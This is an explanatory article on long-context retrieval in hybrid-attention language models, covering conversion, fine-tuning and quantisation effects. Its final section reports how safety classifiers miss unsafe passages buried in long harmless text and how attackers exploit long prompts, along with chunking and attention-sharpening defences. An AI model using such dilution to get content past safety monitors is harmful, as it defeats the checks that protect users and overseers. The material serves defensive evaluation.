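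For M2, a model with 230 billion parameters, MiniMax tried another kind of hybrid. It replaced some full-attention layers with sliding-window layers and continued training for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It varied the ratio of layers, mixed the two kinds of attention within layers as well as between them, changed the position signal and added attention sinks. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) compares full attention with one such hybrid before fine-tuning:

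| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| MATH | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| RULER, several queries, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, several queries, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| MTOB, translation from Kalamang | 60.0 | 45.0 |
| MTOB, translation into Kalamang | 44.8 | 27.2 |

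The largest RULER gap, 90 against 72, is on common-words extraction, which tests aggregation, so a model could fail it and still find every needle. On the needle task with several queries, which does test retrieval, the hybrid's error rate at 128,000 tokens was 7%, compared with 1% for full attention. The two error rates were equal at 32,000 tokens, so a test that stopped there would have missed the difference.

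In MTOB, a model uses reference material to translate to and from Kalamang, a language with very few speakers. The model has to find the right words and grammar rules in the material and then apply them, which makes MTOB a more demanding test of reading than finding a planted number. The hybrid lost 15 points in one direction and nearly 18 in the other.

After fine-tuning, the hybrid had no consistent disadvantage on tasks of up to 32,000 tokens but did clearly worse on longer ones. Among the agent tasks, its score fell from 54.7 to 50.2 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and from 32.5 to 21.0 on a simulated telecom support task, but rose from 62.3 to 67.5 on a similar retail task. Long agent tasks involve far more than retrieval, so we can't tell from these scores how many of the extra failures came from a missed detail.

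Sun attributes the failure to the conversion. By his analysis, retrieval heads and other long-range attention patterns form early in pre-training, and later training can hardly move them. If a layer containing one of those heads becomes a sliding-window layer, the model loses some of its ability to retrieve distant text. Developers could keep full attention for the important heads, but he thinks identifying them all is nearly impossible.

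This explanation would reconcile MiniMax's result with Xiaomi's. Xiaomi's hybrids had short windows from the start, so their retrieval heads could form in the full-attention layers. MiniMax had no hybrid of M2's size trained that way. Sun himself refers readers to the long-context performance of gpt-oss and Gemma, which use sliding windows. So M2 is strong evidence against converting a large model to sliding windows late in training, but much weaker evidence against hybrids in general.

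The decision was based on practical problems as well as quality. Linear attention had less mature software, was more sensitive to low-precision storage, and made it harder to reuse saved computation when a conversation resumed.

MiniMax has since moved to sparse attention in its next series, M3. Sparse attention avoids the problem with windows because the layer can still reach any earlier token that it selects. An experiment in the *Kwai Summary Attention V2 Technical Report* (2026) suggests that selection can work very well in principle. In a trained hybrid at 128,000 tokens, the researchers restricted the full-attention layers to the most useful blocks, about 4% of the text. These blocks had received about 82% of the attention, and the model retrieved almost as well as before. But an oracle chose the blocks, using information that a working model would not have.

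A working model needs an indexer to find the blocks. With an indexer added and its other layers compressed further, Kuaishou's 1.9-billion-parameter model still beat the earlier report's full-attention model on retrieval, though that is the same weak baseline as before. Results got worse on tasks such as frequent-word extraction. Reading 4% of the input is not enough when the answer depends on every part of it, however accurate the indexer is.

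### What makes a deficit more likely

Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues converted or restricted five models so that none had full-attention layers. The best version of any of them averaged 27 on the RULER tasks, while its full-attention original scored nearly 100. The study didn't include hybrids that keep some full-attention layers, so it shows how much scores fall when all of those layers are removed, but not whether keeping a few would prevent the drop.

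In small models, the retrieval deficit mostly disappears as the share of full-attention layers rises from none to one in four. Adding more full attention after that does not always help. The Kuaishou researchers tested converted models that combine summary attention with full attention. The average RULER score was 78.7 with equal numbers of summary and full-attention layers, 83.0 at 3:1, 83.8 at 5:1 and 78.7 at 8:1. These averages cover lengths up to 64,000 tokens, and the best ratio varied with length. The results don't establish a precise optimum, but they are a reason to be more suspicious of a hybrid at 24:1 than of one at 3:1.

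Which replacement for full attention retrieves most reliably depends on whether the model was trained from scratch or converted from an existing full-attention model. Linear layers beat sliding windows in MiniMax's early tests, and again at every length when Kuaishou trained from scratch. After conversion, windows did better up to 64,000 tokens. This makes sense because a sliding-window layer can keep using the model's existing attention weights, while a linear layer has to learn a new way of storing text. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues also found that windows did better than linear layers when they applied the windows without additional training. With Llama-3.1-8B, a 512-token window scored 24.5 on the RULER tasks and a converted linear model scored 0.9.

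(Part of the windows' advantage there is luck. If the needle can be anywhere in a 4,000-token input, a 512-token window contains it about one time in eight, and the window version found between 19% and 23% of needles at that length.)

Input length matters mainly in relation to the lengths used in training. The M2 hybrid showed no retrieval deficit at 32,000 tokens and a small one at 128,000, while in Kuaishou's tests the hybrids did comparatively better as inputs grew. When inputs are longer than any in training, the linear layers themselves can make results worse. *Mechanics of Long-Context Hybrid Models Part 1.1* (2026) describes hybrids whose full-attention layers have no position signal. Limiting their linear layers to a recent window, such as 4,096 tokens, clearly improved results beyond the training length. The models did better even though these layers retrieved less, probably because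 without this limit, very long inputs put the layers' states into a condition they never reached in training.

The matched comparisons with published scores above stop at 128,000 tokens, about half the length of the contract file. Their trends point in different directions, so nobody can extend them to 250,000 tokens with much confidence.

The type of task may be the most useful warning sign of less reliable retrieval. Hybrids did well on single needles almost everywhere, but they did worse at identifying frequent or common words in three separate experiments, with sliding windows, linear layers and sparse selection. This is a little surprising, because a fixed-size state seems well suited to keeping rough counts. However, Wang and colleagues found no link between performance on these tasks and the share of full-attention layers, and Kuaishou's hybrid did better than full attention at frequent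 words after conversion.

Similar clauses are a bigger concern for the reviewer than word counts. In the small models that Enouen and Galhotra tested, both hybrids confused similar labels more often than full attention did. She has little reason to worry if the file contains one oddly worded termination clause, but more reason to worry about a hybrid if the file contains several similar ones, especially if the developer made the hybrid by conversion.

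### Scores of released models

Comparisons between released models are the weakest evidence, because the models differ in their data, size and fine-tuning as well as in their attention layers. They can still show whether a hybrid can retrieve reliably. Before fine-tuning, the hybrid MiMo-V2-Flash scored 98.6% at 128,000 tokens on a test with several needles. Two models that use full attention with MLA, the method that shrinks each token's cache entry, scored 99.5% (Kimi K2) and 97.2% (DeepSeek-V3.1). At 256,000 tokens, roughly the length of the contract file, MiMo-V2-Flash scored 96.7%. The other two models could not take inputs that long.

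Results on GSM-Infinite, which buries mathematics problems in long text, show that comparing a hybrid with a single full-attention model can easily mislead. Between 16,000 and 128,000 tokens, the score of the hybrid MiMo-V2-Flash fell from 37.7 to 29.0. Kimi K2, which has full attention, fell from 34.6 to 8.8, but DeepSeek-V3.1, which also has full attention, fell only from 41.5 to 28.7. Something other than full attention must therefore explain most of Kimi K2's decline.

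Xiaomi similarly suggests that sparse attention has an inherent disadvantage when long inputs contain a lot of irrelevant text, citing DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which fell from 50.4 at 16,000 tokens to 25.7 at 128,000. DeepSeek-V3.1 has the same number of parameters, so comparing the two is fairer than most such comparisons. V3.2-Exp was 9 points ahead of V3.1 at 16,000 tokens and 3 points behind at 128,000. One pair of models is weak evidence, however, and Xiaomi notes that V3.2-Exp may have failed to follow the prompt in the needle tests, where it scored only 94.3% at 128,000 tokens and about 86% at shorter lengths.

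MRCR separates released models more clearly than plain needle tests do. Xiaomi says that the finished MiMo-V2-Flash beats larger full-attention models on MRCR. At one million tokens, the reported scores are 83.5 for DeepSeek-V4 and 92.9 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek-V4 has no full-attention layers, and compressing the input may have lowered its score. However, Claude's attention design is not public, so Opus 4.6 could also be a hybrid.

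## Can fine-tuning or conversion damage retrieval in a hybrid model?

Fine-tuning and conversion can both damage retrieval, sometimes severely, but the damage varies widely between models. One example is MiniMax's expensive, failed conversion to sliding windows. Experiments on smaller models change one step at a time, so they show more clearly which step causes the damage.

### How a conversion works

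Converting a trained model costs far less than training a hybrid from scratch. Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, converted Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 2.3 billion tokens of text, less than 0.01% of Qwen3's original training data. Their method, HALO, uses distillation, in which a new model learns to reproduce the outputs of an existing one:

1. For each full-attention layer, create a linear-attention layer and copy the old layer's query, key, value and output matrices into it.
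2. Train each new layer separately to give the same output as the layer it may replace.
3. Keep full attention in a quarter of the layers and put the new linear layers in place of the rest.
4. Train the whole hybrid to match the original model's probabilities for the next token.
5. Train it further on longer inputs, of about 16,000 tokens.

The resulting models, called HypeNet, also drop the position signal from the full-attention layers and add it to the linear ones. When Chen and colleagues left the signal in the full-attention layers of the 2-billion-parameter model, its average needle score at 128,000 tokens fell from 79.9% to 19.7%.

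Conversion still reduced retrieval accuracy at lengths the original model could handle. On RULER's third single-needle task, which requires retrieving a 32-digit identifier, Qwen3-1.7B scored 98.4% at 64,000 tokens and the HypeNet made from it scored 72.6%. At 128,000 tokens the hybrid scored higher, with 44.8% to the original's 14.8%, because Qwen3-1.7B performs poorly on inputs that long.

Chen and colleagues warn that their conversion may also weaken instruction-following and alignment, because it trains on ordinary web text rather than the data that taught the original model those behaviours. They consider this a shortcoming of all current methods for distilling hybrids.

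### Which layers to keep

Since retrieval heads sit in only a few layers, converting the wrong layer can remove an ability that later training may not restore. HALO therefore replaces one layer at a time and scores each layer *i*:

$$s_i = \frac{\max_j R(M^{(j)}) - R(M^{(i)})}{\max_j C(M^{(j)}) - C(M^{(i)}) + \epsilon}$$

Here *M* with index *i* is the model with only layer *i* replaced, *R* is its accuracy at finding facts in a text, and *C* is its accuracy on commonsense questions. The method keeps the layers with the highest scores. In an invented example, the best values are 0.70 for *R* and 0.60 for *C*. Replacing layer A gives 0.50 and 0.58, so A scores 0.20/0.02 = 10. Replacing layer B gives 0.66 and 0.56, so B scores 0.04/0.04 = 1. The method would therefore keep A before B.

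The formula's constant ε is only 0.000001, so the layer whose replacement hurts commonsense performance least gets an enormous score if replacing it noticeably reduces recall.

It still worked better than the alternatives in Chen and colleagues' own comparison. They converted Qwen3-1.7B several times, changing only the method of choosing layers. The needle scores are averages over the three single-needle tasks.

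| Full-attention layers kept | Commonsense (%) | Needles at 8,000 tokens (%) | Needles at 128,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO's choice | 55.9 | 94.9 | 79.9 |
| Choice by the method of Jet-Nemotron, an earlier converted hybrid | 55.0 | 88.7 | 63.7 |
| Choice by KL-LS, which compares predictions with the original's | 55.3 | 85.7 | 58.3 |
| Evenly spaced | 54.0 | 78.1 | 61.9 |
| Evenly spaced in the second half | 55.8 | 42.5 | 39.2 |
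| None | 56.0 | 64.1 | 0.0 |

The version without any full attention had the highest commonsense score and found no needles at all at 128,000 tokens.

Scoring layers one at a time ignores how they work together. If two layers can each do the same lookup, replacing either one alone does little harm, and a method like HALO's might convert both. Testing every combination is impractical, since there are about 1.2 million ways to keep 7 layers out of 28. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, instead give each layer a dial α that mixes its two versions:

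$$H_{\text{mix}} = \alpha H_{\text{full}} + (1-\alpha) H_{\text{linear}}$$

The method adjusts all the layers' α values together to keep the model's internal representations close to the original's, with a penalty for using full attention. The layers with the highest α keep full attention. The adjustment took 2.1 GPU hours, compared with 15.4 for HALO's selection.

Changing only the choice of layers made a very large difference to retrieval. On the third needle task at 128,000 tokens, hybrids made from Qwen3-1.7B scored 16.4% with evenly spaced layers, 67.4% with the layers chosen using HALO, and 94.4% with the layers chosen by Lan and colleagues.

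That last score probably overstates how well their method works, because they tuned it on passkeys hidden in long documents, which is nearly the same task as the test. On FDA, which requires extracting fields from real documents, the three choices scored 56.6%, 70.5% and 71.6%, and the original model scored 79.0%. In a smaller model with 0.6 billion parameters, the layers HALO chose did better on the third needle at 128,000 tokens, scoring 57.2% against 45.6%. There is therefore strong evidence that the choice of layers matters, but weaker evidence about which method chooses them best.

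### Fine-tuning on written-out reasoning

Fine-tuning can damage retrieval even after a successful conversion. Developers often fine-tune models on written-out solutions, known as chain-of-thought data, to improve their mathematics. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, from June 2026, reports how this affected HypeNet at three sizes and Jet-Nemotron-2B. The researchers trained each model for only 100 steps, on inputs of up to about 16,000 tokens, then ran the single-needle tests at up to 256,000 tokens.

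They also tried a repair that needs no training. After fine-tuning, they copied the old query and key matrices back into the full-attention layers and left everything else as it was. These are the results at 256,000 tokens, about the length of the contract file:

| Model and test | Before (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After repair (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-9B, needle 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
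| HypeNet-9B, needle 2 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| HypeNet-9B, needle 3 | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
| HypeNet-5B, needle 2 | 93.4 | 83.6 | 85.4 |
| HypeNet-5B, needle 3 | 75.2 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| HypeNet-2B, needle 2 | 56.2 | 41.8 | 40.8 |
| HypeNet-2B, needle 3 | 23.4 | 10.6 | 30.2 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B, needle 2 | 22.2 | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B, needle 3 | 40.6 | 27.8 | 34.0 |

The fine-tuning improved HypeNet-9B's mathematics, as the researchers intended, raising its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, from 15.3% to 62.3%. The repair lowered that score by only 3 points.

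Needles 1 and 2 differ only in their filler, which is repetitive text in the first and essays in the second. After fine-tuning, HypeNet-9B could evidently still retain a number across 256,000 tokens but could no longer pick it out of varied prose.

### Why distant links might weaken

The researchers' explanation concerns which links between tokens get trained. Training changes each weight according to its gradient, which measures how much a small change in the weight would alter the prediction error. Let *g*(τ) be the average size of the gradient on the attention score between two tokens that are τ tokens apart. The paper's theorem is:

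$$g(\tau) \le C\, e^{-\tau/W}, \qquad W = \frac{-1}{\ln \rho}$$

*C* depends on how large the model's gradients and values can get. ρ lies between 0 and 1, and a higher ρ means that the text's dependence on what came before fades more slowly. With ρ = 0.99, *W* is about 99.5 tokens, and at a distance of 1,000 tokens the bound has shrunk to 0.00004 of its starting value. Links as long as the one from the reviewer's question back to page 312 would get almost no training.

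The same query and key matrices are used to look up both nearby and distant text. If nearly all the updates come from nearby pairs, the matrices become tuned to nearby text and get worse at long-range lookups. The value matrices, which determine what a lookup returns, get a useful signal at every position, so the repair restores only the query and key matrices.

The theorem rests on these assumptions, in plain words:

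- The reasoning moves through a finite set of hidden states. Each state depends only on the one before it, and each token only on the current state.
- The influence of any earlier state fades steadily.
- Gradients and value vectors cannot exceed some maximum size.
- The model already predicts almost as well as possible, so its errors average out to zero given the text so far.

The first is a simplification, as the researchers acknowledge. A real derivation may use a definition from 3,000 tokens earlier. This fits the model only if the hidden state still contains that definition.

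The proof also has a gap. The theorem is about the average size of the gradients, but the proof bounds the size of their average. For example, gradients of +1 and −1 have an average size of 1, but their average is 0. The stated bound therefore does not follow from the proof, although it could still be true.

In HypeNet-2B, the gradients in the full-attention layers declined roughly exponentially with distance, as the explanation predicts, but in Qwen2.5-3B, a full-attention model, they levelled off at long distances. The explanation's assumptions don't depend on how many layers use full attention, so if it were based purely on the data, it should have held for both models.

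The theorem also doesn't explain why reasoning text would be worse than other text. The researchers apply the same bound to ordinary pre-training data, and even found that tokens recur over longer distances in mathematical reasoning than in prose, with decay lengths of about 172 and 115 tokens. They blame a mismatch between how far back the model must look in reasoning text and how far back training strengthens its links. That may be right, but it doesn't follow from the theorem.

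### How well the results fit

Restoring the old weights gives better evidence than the theorem does. In HypeNet-2B, the second needle score at 128,000 tokens fell from 88.0% to 48.4% after fine-tuning. Restoring the old query and key matrices raised it to 83.2%, while restoring the old value matrices instead lowered it to 36.6%. Freezing the queries and keys during fine-tuning kept the score at 76.4%. Changes to the queries and keys clearly caused most of the loss in this model.

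The repair recovered much less in HypeNet-9B, only 10 of the 58 points lost on the second needle at 256,000 tokens. Something else must have changed too, and the linear-attention layers are a likely cause. Zeng and colleagues found that these layers build the query for the lookup, so restoring an old query matrix may not help if its input has changed.

Ordinary instruction tuning on Tulu-3, a set of general instructions and answers, improved HypeNet-9B's retrieval at 256,000 tokens from 67.2% to 78.4% on the second needle and from 52.0% to 86.8% on the third. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always damage retrieval. The comparison doesn't show that reasoning steps caused the loss, because the two datasets also differ in subject and style. Short instructions and answers presumably contain few long-range links too, so a lack of such links can't fully explain the loss.

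The size of the loss is hard to predict. After fine-tuning, HypeNet-5B lost about 10 points on each of the two harder needles at 256,000 tokens, but at 128,000 its score on the third needle rose slightly, from 87.2% to 90.6%. Its attention still shifted towards nearby text. In the layer that changed most, the average attention distance fell in 25 of 32 heads. Such a shift evidently doesn't have to reduce retrieval much.

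Fine-tuning on a second reasoning dataset, OpenThoughts-3, produced a similar difference between the models. On the second needle at 256,000 tokens, HypeNet-9B fell from 67.2% to 22.4%, while HypeNet-5B fell only from 93.4% to 89.6%. On the third needle, HypeNet-5B scored 75.2% before any fine-tuning and 79.4% after the repair. The researchers describe this as a recovery, but their table appears to put the score after fine-tuning, before the repair, at 91.4%. If so, fine-tuning improved retrieval and the repair undid most of the gain.

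The scores before fine-tuning are also strange, because they improved when the input doubled in length. HypeNet-9B scored 64.2% on the second needle at 32,000 tokens and 95.8% at 64,000. On the third, it scored 53.0% and 95.0%. Forgetting distant text would not explain this. Chance is also unlikely, since every score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 prompts per setting and a typical error of about 2 points. Fine-tuning raised the scores at 32,000 tokens to 89.0% and 98.2%, so perhaps the model had sometimes answered in the wrong form and fine-tuning fixed that.

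Other papers give very different scores for what seem to be the same models. Before fine-tuning, Jet-Nemotron-2B found the easiest needle every time at 128,000 tokens in *Attention Amnesia*, but never in Chen and colleagues' tests. Neither paper explains the difference, and a software setting could easily be the cause. HypeNet-2B scored 48.8% on the third needle at 32,000 tokens in one paper and 87.2% in the other. For the lower score, the researchers had repeated the conversion themselves with some mathematical text added, so a modest change of data may have lowered the score by nearly 40 points before fine-tuning began.

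Is the harm specific to hybrids? The researchers did test full-attention models, though only up to 64,000 tokens:

| Model | Needle 2 at 64,000 tokens, before → after (%) | Needle 3 at 64,000 tokens, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-9B (hybrid) | 95.8 → 64.2 | 95.0 → 90.0 |
| HypeNet-5B (hybrid) | 99.8 → 100.0 | 94.2 → 96.6 |
| Mistral-7B (full attention) | 90.2 → 59.6 | 81.0 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (full attention) | 95.8 → 92.6 | 98.6 → 99.4 |
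| Qwen2.5-3B (full attention) | 94.6 → 93.8 | 99.6 → 90.8 |

Mistral-7B lost as much as HypeNet-9B on the second needle and far more on the third. The repair covered only the quarter of Mistral's layers that mattered most for retrieval, and it raised the third-needle score from 4.8% to 5.4%. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* attributes the stability of the Qwen2.5 models to their many full-attention layers, but Mistral-7B also uses full attention in every layer.

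Fine-tuning on reasoning can damage retrieval in both hybrid and full-attention models, though some models of each kind are almost unaffected. Hybrids may still be more vulnerable on average. The best test would be to give the original Qwen3 models the same fine-tuning as the HypeNets made from them, but the published controls don't include this. They also don't include hybrids trained from scratch, such as Qwen3.5, so the results are little evidence of how those would respond.

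### Storing the state less precisely

Operators can also change a model without any training through quantisation, which stores its numbers with fewer bits. Quantisation affects linear attention differently from full attention. A full-attention layer rounds each cache entry once, while a linear-attention layer that stores its state at low precision rounds the whole state after every token, so earlier rounding errors carry over into each new state.

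Fading limits the build-up. If each step adds an error of at most ε and the old state shrinks by a factor α, the total error in the simplest gated layer can never exceed

$$\epsilon\,(1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots) = \frac{\epsilon}{1-\alpha}$$

That is 100ε for α = 0.99 and 10,000ε for α = 0.9999. Heads that retain information longer also retain errors longer. In *Quantizing Recurrent Language Models Is Easier Than You Think*, Nazari, Tumma and colleagues (2026) therefore give more bits to the heads that fade slowly. In Qwen3.5-9B, storing every head's state at 4 bits raised the median prediction error by 0.825. Using 6 bits for the slower-fading half and 4 for the rest raised it by only 0.006.

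Storing the state at 8 bits instead of 32 did not lower either model's retrieval score on RULER at 32,000 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B scored 94.6% with the 32-bit state and 94.7% with the 8-bit one, while Nvidia's Nemotron-H scored 88.0% and 88.3%. Storing the weights at 4 bits and the activations at 8 lowered Nemotron-H's score to 85.4%, but Qwen3.5-9B still scored 94.9%.

However, RULER answers are short, so the model rounds its state only a few times before it finishes. Scores fell more on tasks with longer answers. On AIME, a mathematics competition that requires long written reasoning, the 8-bit state lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score from 82.3% to 79.5%.

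*LeapQuant* (2026) reports much larger losses from simpler methods. Storing Qwen3.5-9B's state at 16 bits, an option in two widely used programs for running models, cut its AIME score from 87.9% to 72.1%. A plain 8-bit format cut it to 3.9%. The paper's own 8-bit method, which rounds only once every 16 tokens and keeps the largest values at higher precision, caused no loss.

The number of bits alone therefore doesn't predict the damage well, because how the software groups numbers before rounding can matter just as much. Nazari and colleagues found that an 8-bit state raised Qwen3.5-9B's prediction error by 0.0001 with one grouping and by 0.8767 with another.

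*On State Reduction in Linear Attention* (2026) found that halving the linear-attention state hurt long-context retrieval in a model with only Gated DeltaNet layers. The hybrid Qwen3.5-9B kept its retrieval ability after the same cut, once the researchers had retrained its linear-attention layers. Its full-attention layers were unchanged, so the result fits the earlier evidence that they do most of the recall.

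None of these experiments measures retrieval late in a long answer. *LeapQuant* tests mathematics, science, general knowledge and programming, and Nazari and colleagues' retrieval test ends after the model has written a few words. If the contract reviewer's model writes 30,000 tokens of analysis before it quotes the termination clause, it may have rounded its state 30,000 times by then.

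## What happens to safety checks as inputs grow longer?

Safety checks become much less reliable as inputs grow longer, and full attention does not prevent this. The most detailed evidence concerns safety classifiers, models that label text as safe or unsafe. Developers use them to screen users' messages to a language model and the model's replies. If page 312 of the contract file contained a death threat, most of the classifiers tested on long inputs would probably label the whole file safe.

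### Unsafe passages in harmless text

*LongGuard* applies the needle test to classifiers. It takes short texts that 17 existing benchmarks label as safe or unsafe and places each one in Wikipedia text to make inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the filler harmless, it discards every Wikipedia passage that any classifier in a screening group flagged. A classifier passes the test if it gives the long input the same label as the short text inside it.

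The table shows the percentage of unsafe inputs that each classifier flagged (its recall). The last column shows the percentage of safe inputs that it did not flag at the longest input length.

| Classifier | Built from | Unsafe, 256 words | Unsafe, 4,096 | Unsafe, 16,384 | Unsafe, 32,768 | Safe, 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | gpt-oss | 83.7 | 81.3 | 78.6 | 68.9 | 79.9 |
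| PolyGuard-7B | Qwen2.5 | 91.9 | 87.0 | 74.4 | 50.3 | 77.8 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | Llama 3.1 | 88.4 | 63.3 | 50.2 | 44.5 | 89.1 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | Qwen3 | 87.9 | 80.0 | 62.8 | 33.5 | 95.3 |
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Qwen3 | 83.0 | 70.1 | 50.1 | 32.4 | 94.6 |
| NemotronGuard V2 8B | Llama 3.1 | 64.4 | 17.1 | 21.7 | 25.1 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | Qwen3 | 84.6 | 68.7 | 27.6 | 18.4 | 95.2 |
| NemotronGuard V3 8B | Llama 3.1 | 78.1 | 36.9 | 14.1 | 16.9 | 54.1 |
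| NemotronReasoning-4B | Gemma 3 | 77.2 | 23.6 | 19.8 | 14.6 | 98.9 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | Llama 3.1 | 66.1 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 14.5 | 98.3 |
| LlamaGuard4-12B | Llama 4 Scout | 55.5 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 98.6 |
| WildGuard-7B | Mistral | 86.4 | 13.7 | 2.3 | 0.1 | 56.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Gemma 2 | 41.5 | 6.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The paper's 15 classifiers include the two Qwen3Guard models twice, because they were also tested at a looser setting. At that setting, their recall started lower and fell to 10% and 8%. Across all 15, average recall of unsafe text fell from 73% to 23%.

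The paper describes this fall in recall as monotonic, but recall rose again at the longest inputs for both NemotronGuard models and LlamaGuard4. The clearest case is NemotronGuard V2, whose recall rose from 17% at 4,096 words to 25% at 32,768. It still performed poorly at both lengths. At 4,096 words it wrongly flagged 19% of safe inputs, so it was no more likely to flag an unsafe input than a safe one.

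Recall of safe text barely moved on average, because two larger changes offset each other. (The paper reports a fall of 1.3 points, but the figures in its table average to a rise of 1.3.) In 11 of the 15 cases, the classifier passed more of the safe inputs as they got longer, because it was moving towards calling everything safe. ShieldGemma called everything safe from 16,384 words on. In the other four cases, the classifier increasingly failed to give a readable verdict. At 32,768 words, about 40% of WildGuard's outputs were unreadable, and the study counts those as wrong whichever label was right. An operator who treated an unreadable verdict as a warning would catch some of the unsafe inputs that the study counts as missed.

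Classifiers also detected the unsafe passage more often when it was at the very start or end than at the three positions in between. At 16,384 words, the difference averaged 31 points for user prompts and 18 for model responses.

Wikipedia is an unusual filler, so the researchers repeated the test on six of the classifiers with other kinds of text. Between the shortest and the longest inputs, average recall fell from 69% to 27% in real chat conversations, from 84% to 49% in computer code and from 72% to 39% in Chinese text. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage lowered recall by 2 to 4 points less than random filler did. In ordinary needle tests, distractors did more harm than random filler. But harmless text about explosives, for example, contains no competing threat, and it may even make the classifier more sensitive to the subject.

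The effect doesn't require thousands of words. Many applications add documents from a search to the user's question. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that when five harmless Wikipedia documents were added, classifiers that screen the question changed their verdict in about 14% of cases, and the documents pushed verdicts towards "safe".

### Dilution or length?

As an input grows longer, the unsafe passage makes up a smaller share of it, an effect called dilution. *LongGuard* separates length from dilution by using inputs that contain only the unsafe passage, repeated until it reaches the target length. The averages below cover the 13 models, with Qwen3Guard at its strict setting.

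| Input | Recall at 256 words (%) | Recall at 32,768 words (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe passage in harmless text | 76.0 | 25.1 | 50.9 |
| Unsafe passage repeated throughout | 85.4 | 67.5 | 17.9 |

Length alone cost 18 points. The remaining 33 points, about two-thirds of the loss, occurred only when harmless text surrounded the passage.

Repetition also helps if a classifier can't use text beyond a certain length. The classifier would miss a single passage past that point, but it could still use earlier copies of a repeated one. Some of the 33 points could therefore come from context limits rather than dilution. The longest inputs are roughly 43,000 tokens, and *LongGuard* doesn't list the classifiers' limits. Two classifiers, PolyGuard and YuFeng-XGuard, ran with a position signal stretched by a factor of four to handle such lengths.

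Context limits are unlikely to be the main cause, because most of the drop occurred at shorter input lengths. At 4,096 words (about 5,000 tokens), the average over the 13 models had already fallen from 76% to 45%.

### Why full attention doesn't prevent it

The researchers traced the failure inside six of the classifiers, all of which use full attention: LlamaGuard3, both NemotronGuard models, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard. Their caches still held the whole unsafe passage, so the problem is how much weight that passage gets in the verdict.

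The verdict comes from the last token of the input. As the input grew 128-fold, the share of that token's attention that went to the unsafe passage shrank by a factor of 3 to 5. Evenly spread attention would have cut this share far more, so the attention heads still heavily favoured the passage, but a growing share went to the filler. The "unsafe" score fell relative to the "safe" score in all six classifiers, and in several it often dropped below the "safe" score, making the verdict "safe". With the repeated passage, neither attention nor score showed a general drop.

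Across 48 combinations of model and length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and score, and 0.83 between score and recall, even after the researchers controlled for length. This makes it less likely that attention, score and verdict changed together only because each depended on length.

The researchers also tested the effect of hiding parts of the input, using inputs of 8,192 to 32,768 words. With the full input visible, the six classifiers flagged 47.8% of unsafe inputs. When the researchers hid everything but the unsafe passage and the classifier's own instructions, the figure rose to 70.2%. When they left an equal amount of random filler visible instead, it fell to 24.0%.

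The classifiers raised an alarm in 24% of cases where the text they received contained nothing unsafe. This affects how to read every recall score in the study. A recall of 25% on long inputs, for example, may consist largely of alarms that have little to do with the unsafe passage.

As in other retrieval tasks, attention to the unsafe passage was concentrated in a few heads. The 5% of heads that attended to it most accounted for 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. The underlying language model already used most of these heads, so training a classifier strengthens existing retrieval heads more than it creates new ones. Multiplying the most selective heads' attention to the passage by eight raised recall by only 6.4 points, though the same change to randomly chosen heads had no useful effect. Weak retrieval heads therefore explain part of the failure, but hiding the filler helped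 far more.

### What chunking and sharper attention recover

The simplest remedy is to split the input into chunks, check each chunk separately, and call the whole input unsafe if any chunk is. An unsafe passage of 100 words makes up 0.3% of a 32,768-word input but 39% of a 256-word chunk.

The second remedy sharpens the attention of the retrieval heads by dividing their scores by a temperature τ, a number between 0 and 1, before the softmax step. Suppose, for example, that one unsafe token scores 4 and 1,000 other tokens score 0. The unsafe token gets about 5% of the weight. With τ = 0.5, its score becomes 8 and its weight rises to about 75%. This helps only if the head already scores the unsafe text above everything else, because sharpening also amplifies a wrong ranking. It also requires access to the model's internals, so customers can't apply it to a classifier they can only use through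 someone else's interface.

*LongGuard* chooses the chunk size or the temperature according to the length of the input and whether it is a prompt or a response. It first runs the classifier on the whole input as usual, and applies chunking or the adjusted temperature only if the classifier raises no alarm. The table gives averages for the six full-attention classifiers on inputs not used for tuning. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

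| Method | F1 (%) | Precision (%) | False alarms on safe inputs (%) | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 64.9 | 82.4 | 16.9 | 1× |
| With chunking | 82.0 | 80.3 | 29.4 | 2.9× |
| With sharpened heads | 76.4 | 82.7 | 21.9 | 1.8× |

Chunking removed most of the effect of length. Without chunking, the classifiers' F1 score fell from 83% on the shortest inputs to 40% on the longest, compared with a fall from 85% to 79% with it. Averaged over five test sets, chunking added 40 points for each of the two NemotronGuard models, but only 2 for Qwen3Guard-Gen and none for PolyGuard, which was already fairly robust. Attackers can use long prompts to exploit the classifiers' weakness on long inputs. On two collections of such attacks, chunking raised average detection from 74% to 100% and from 65% to 81%.

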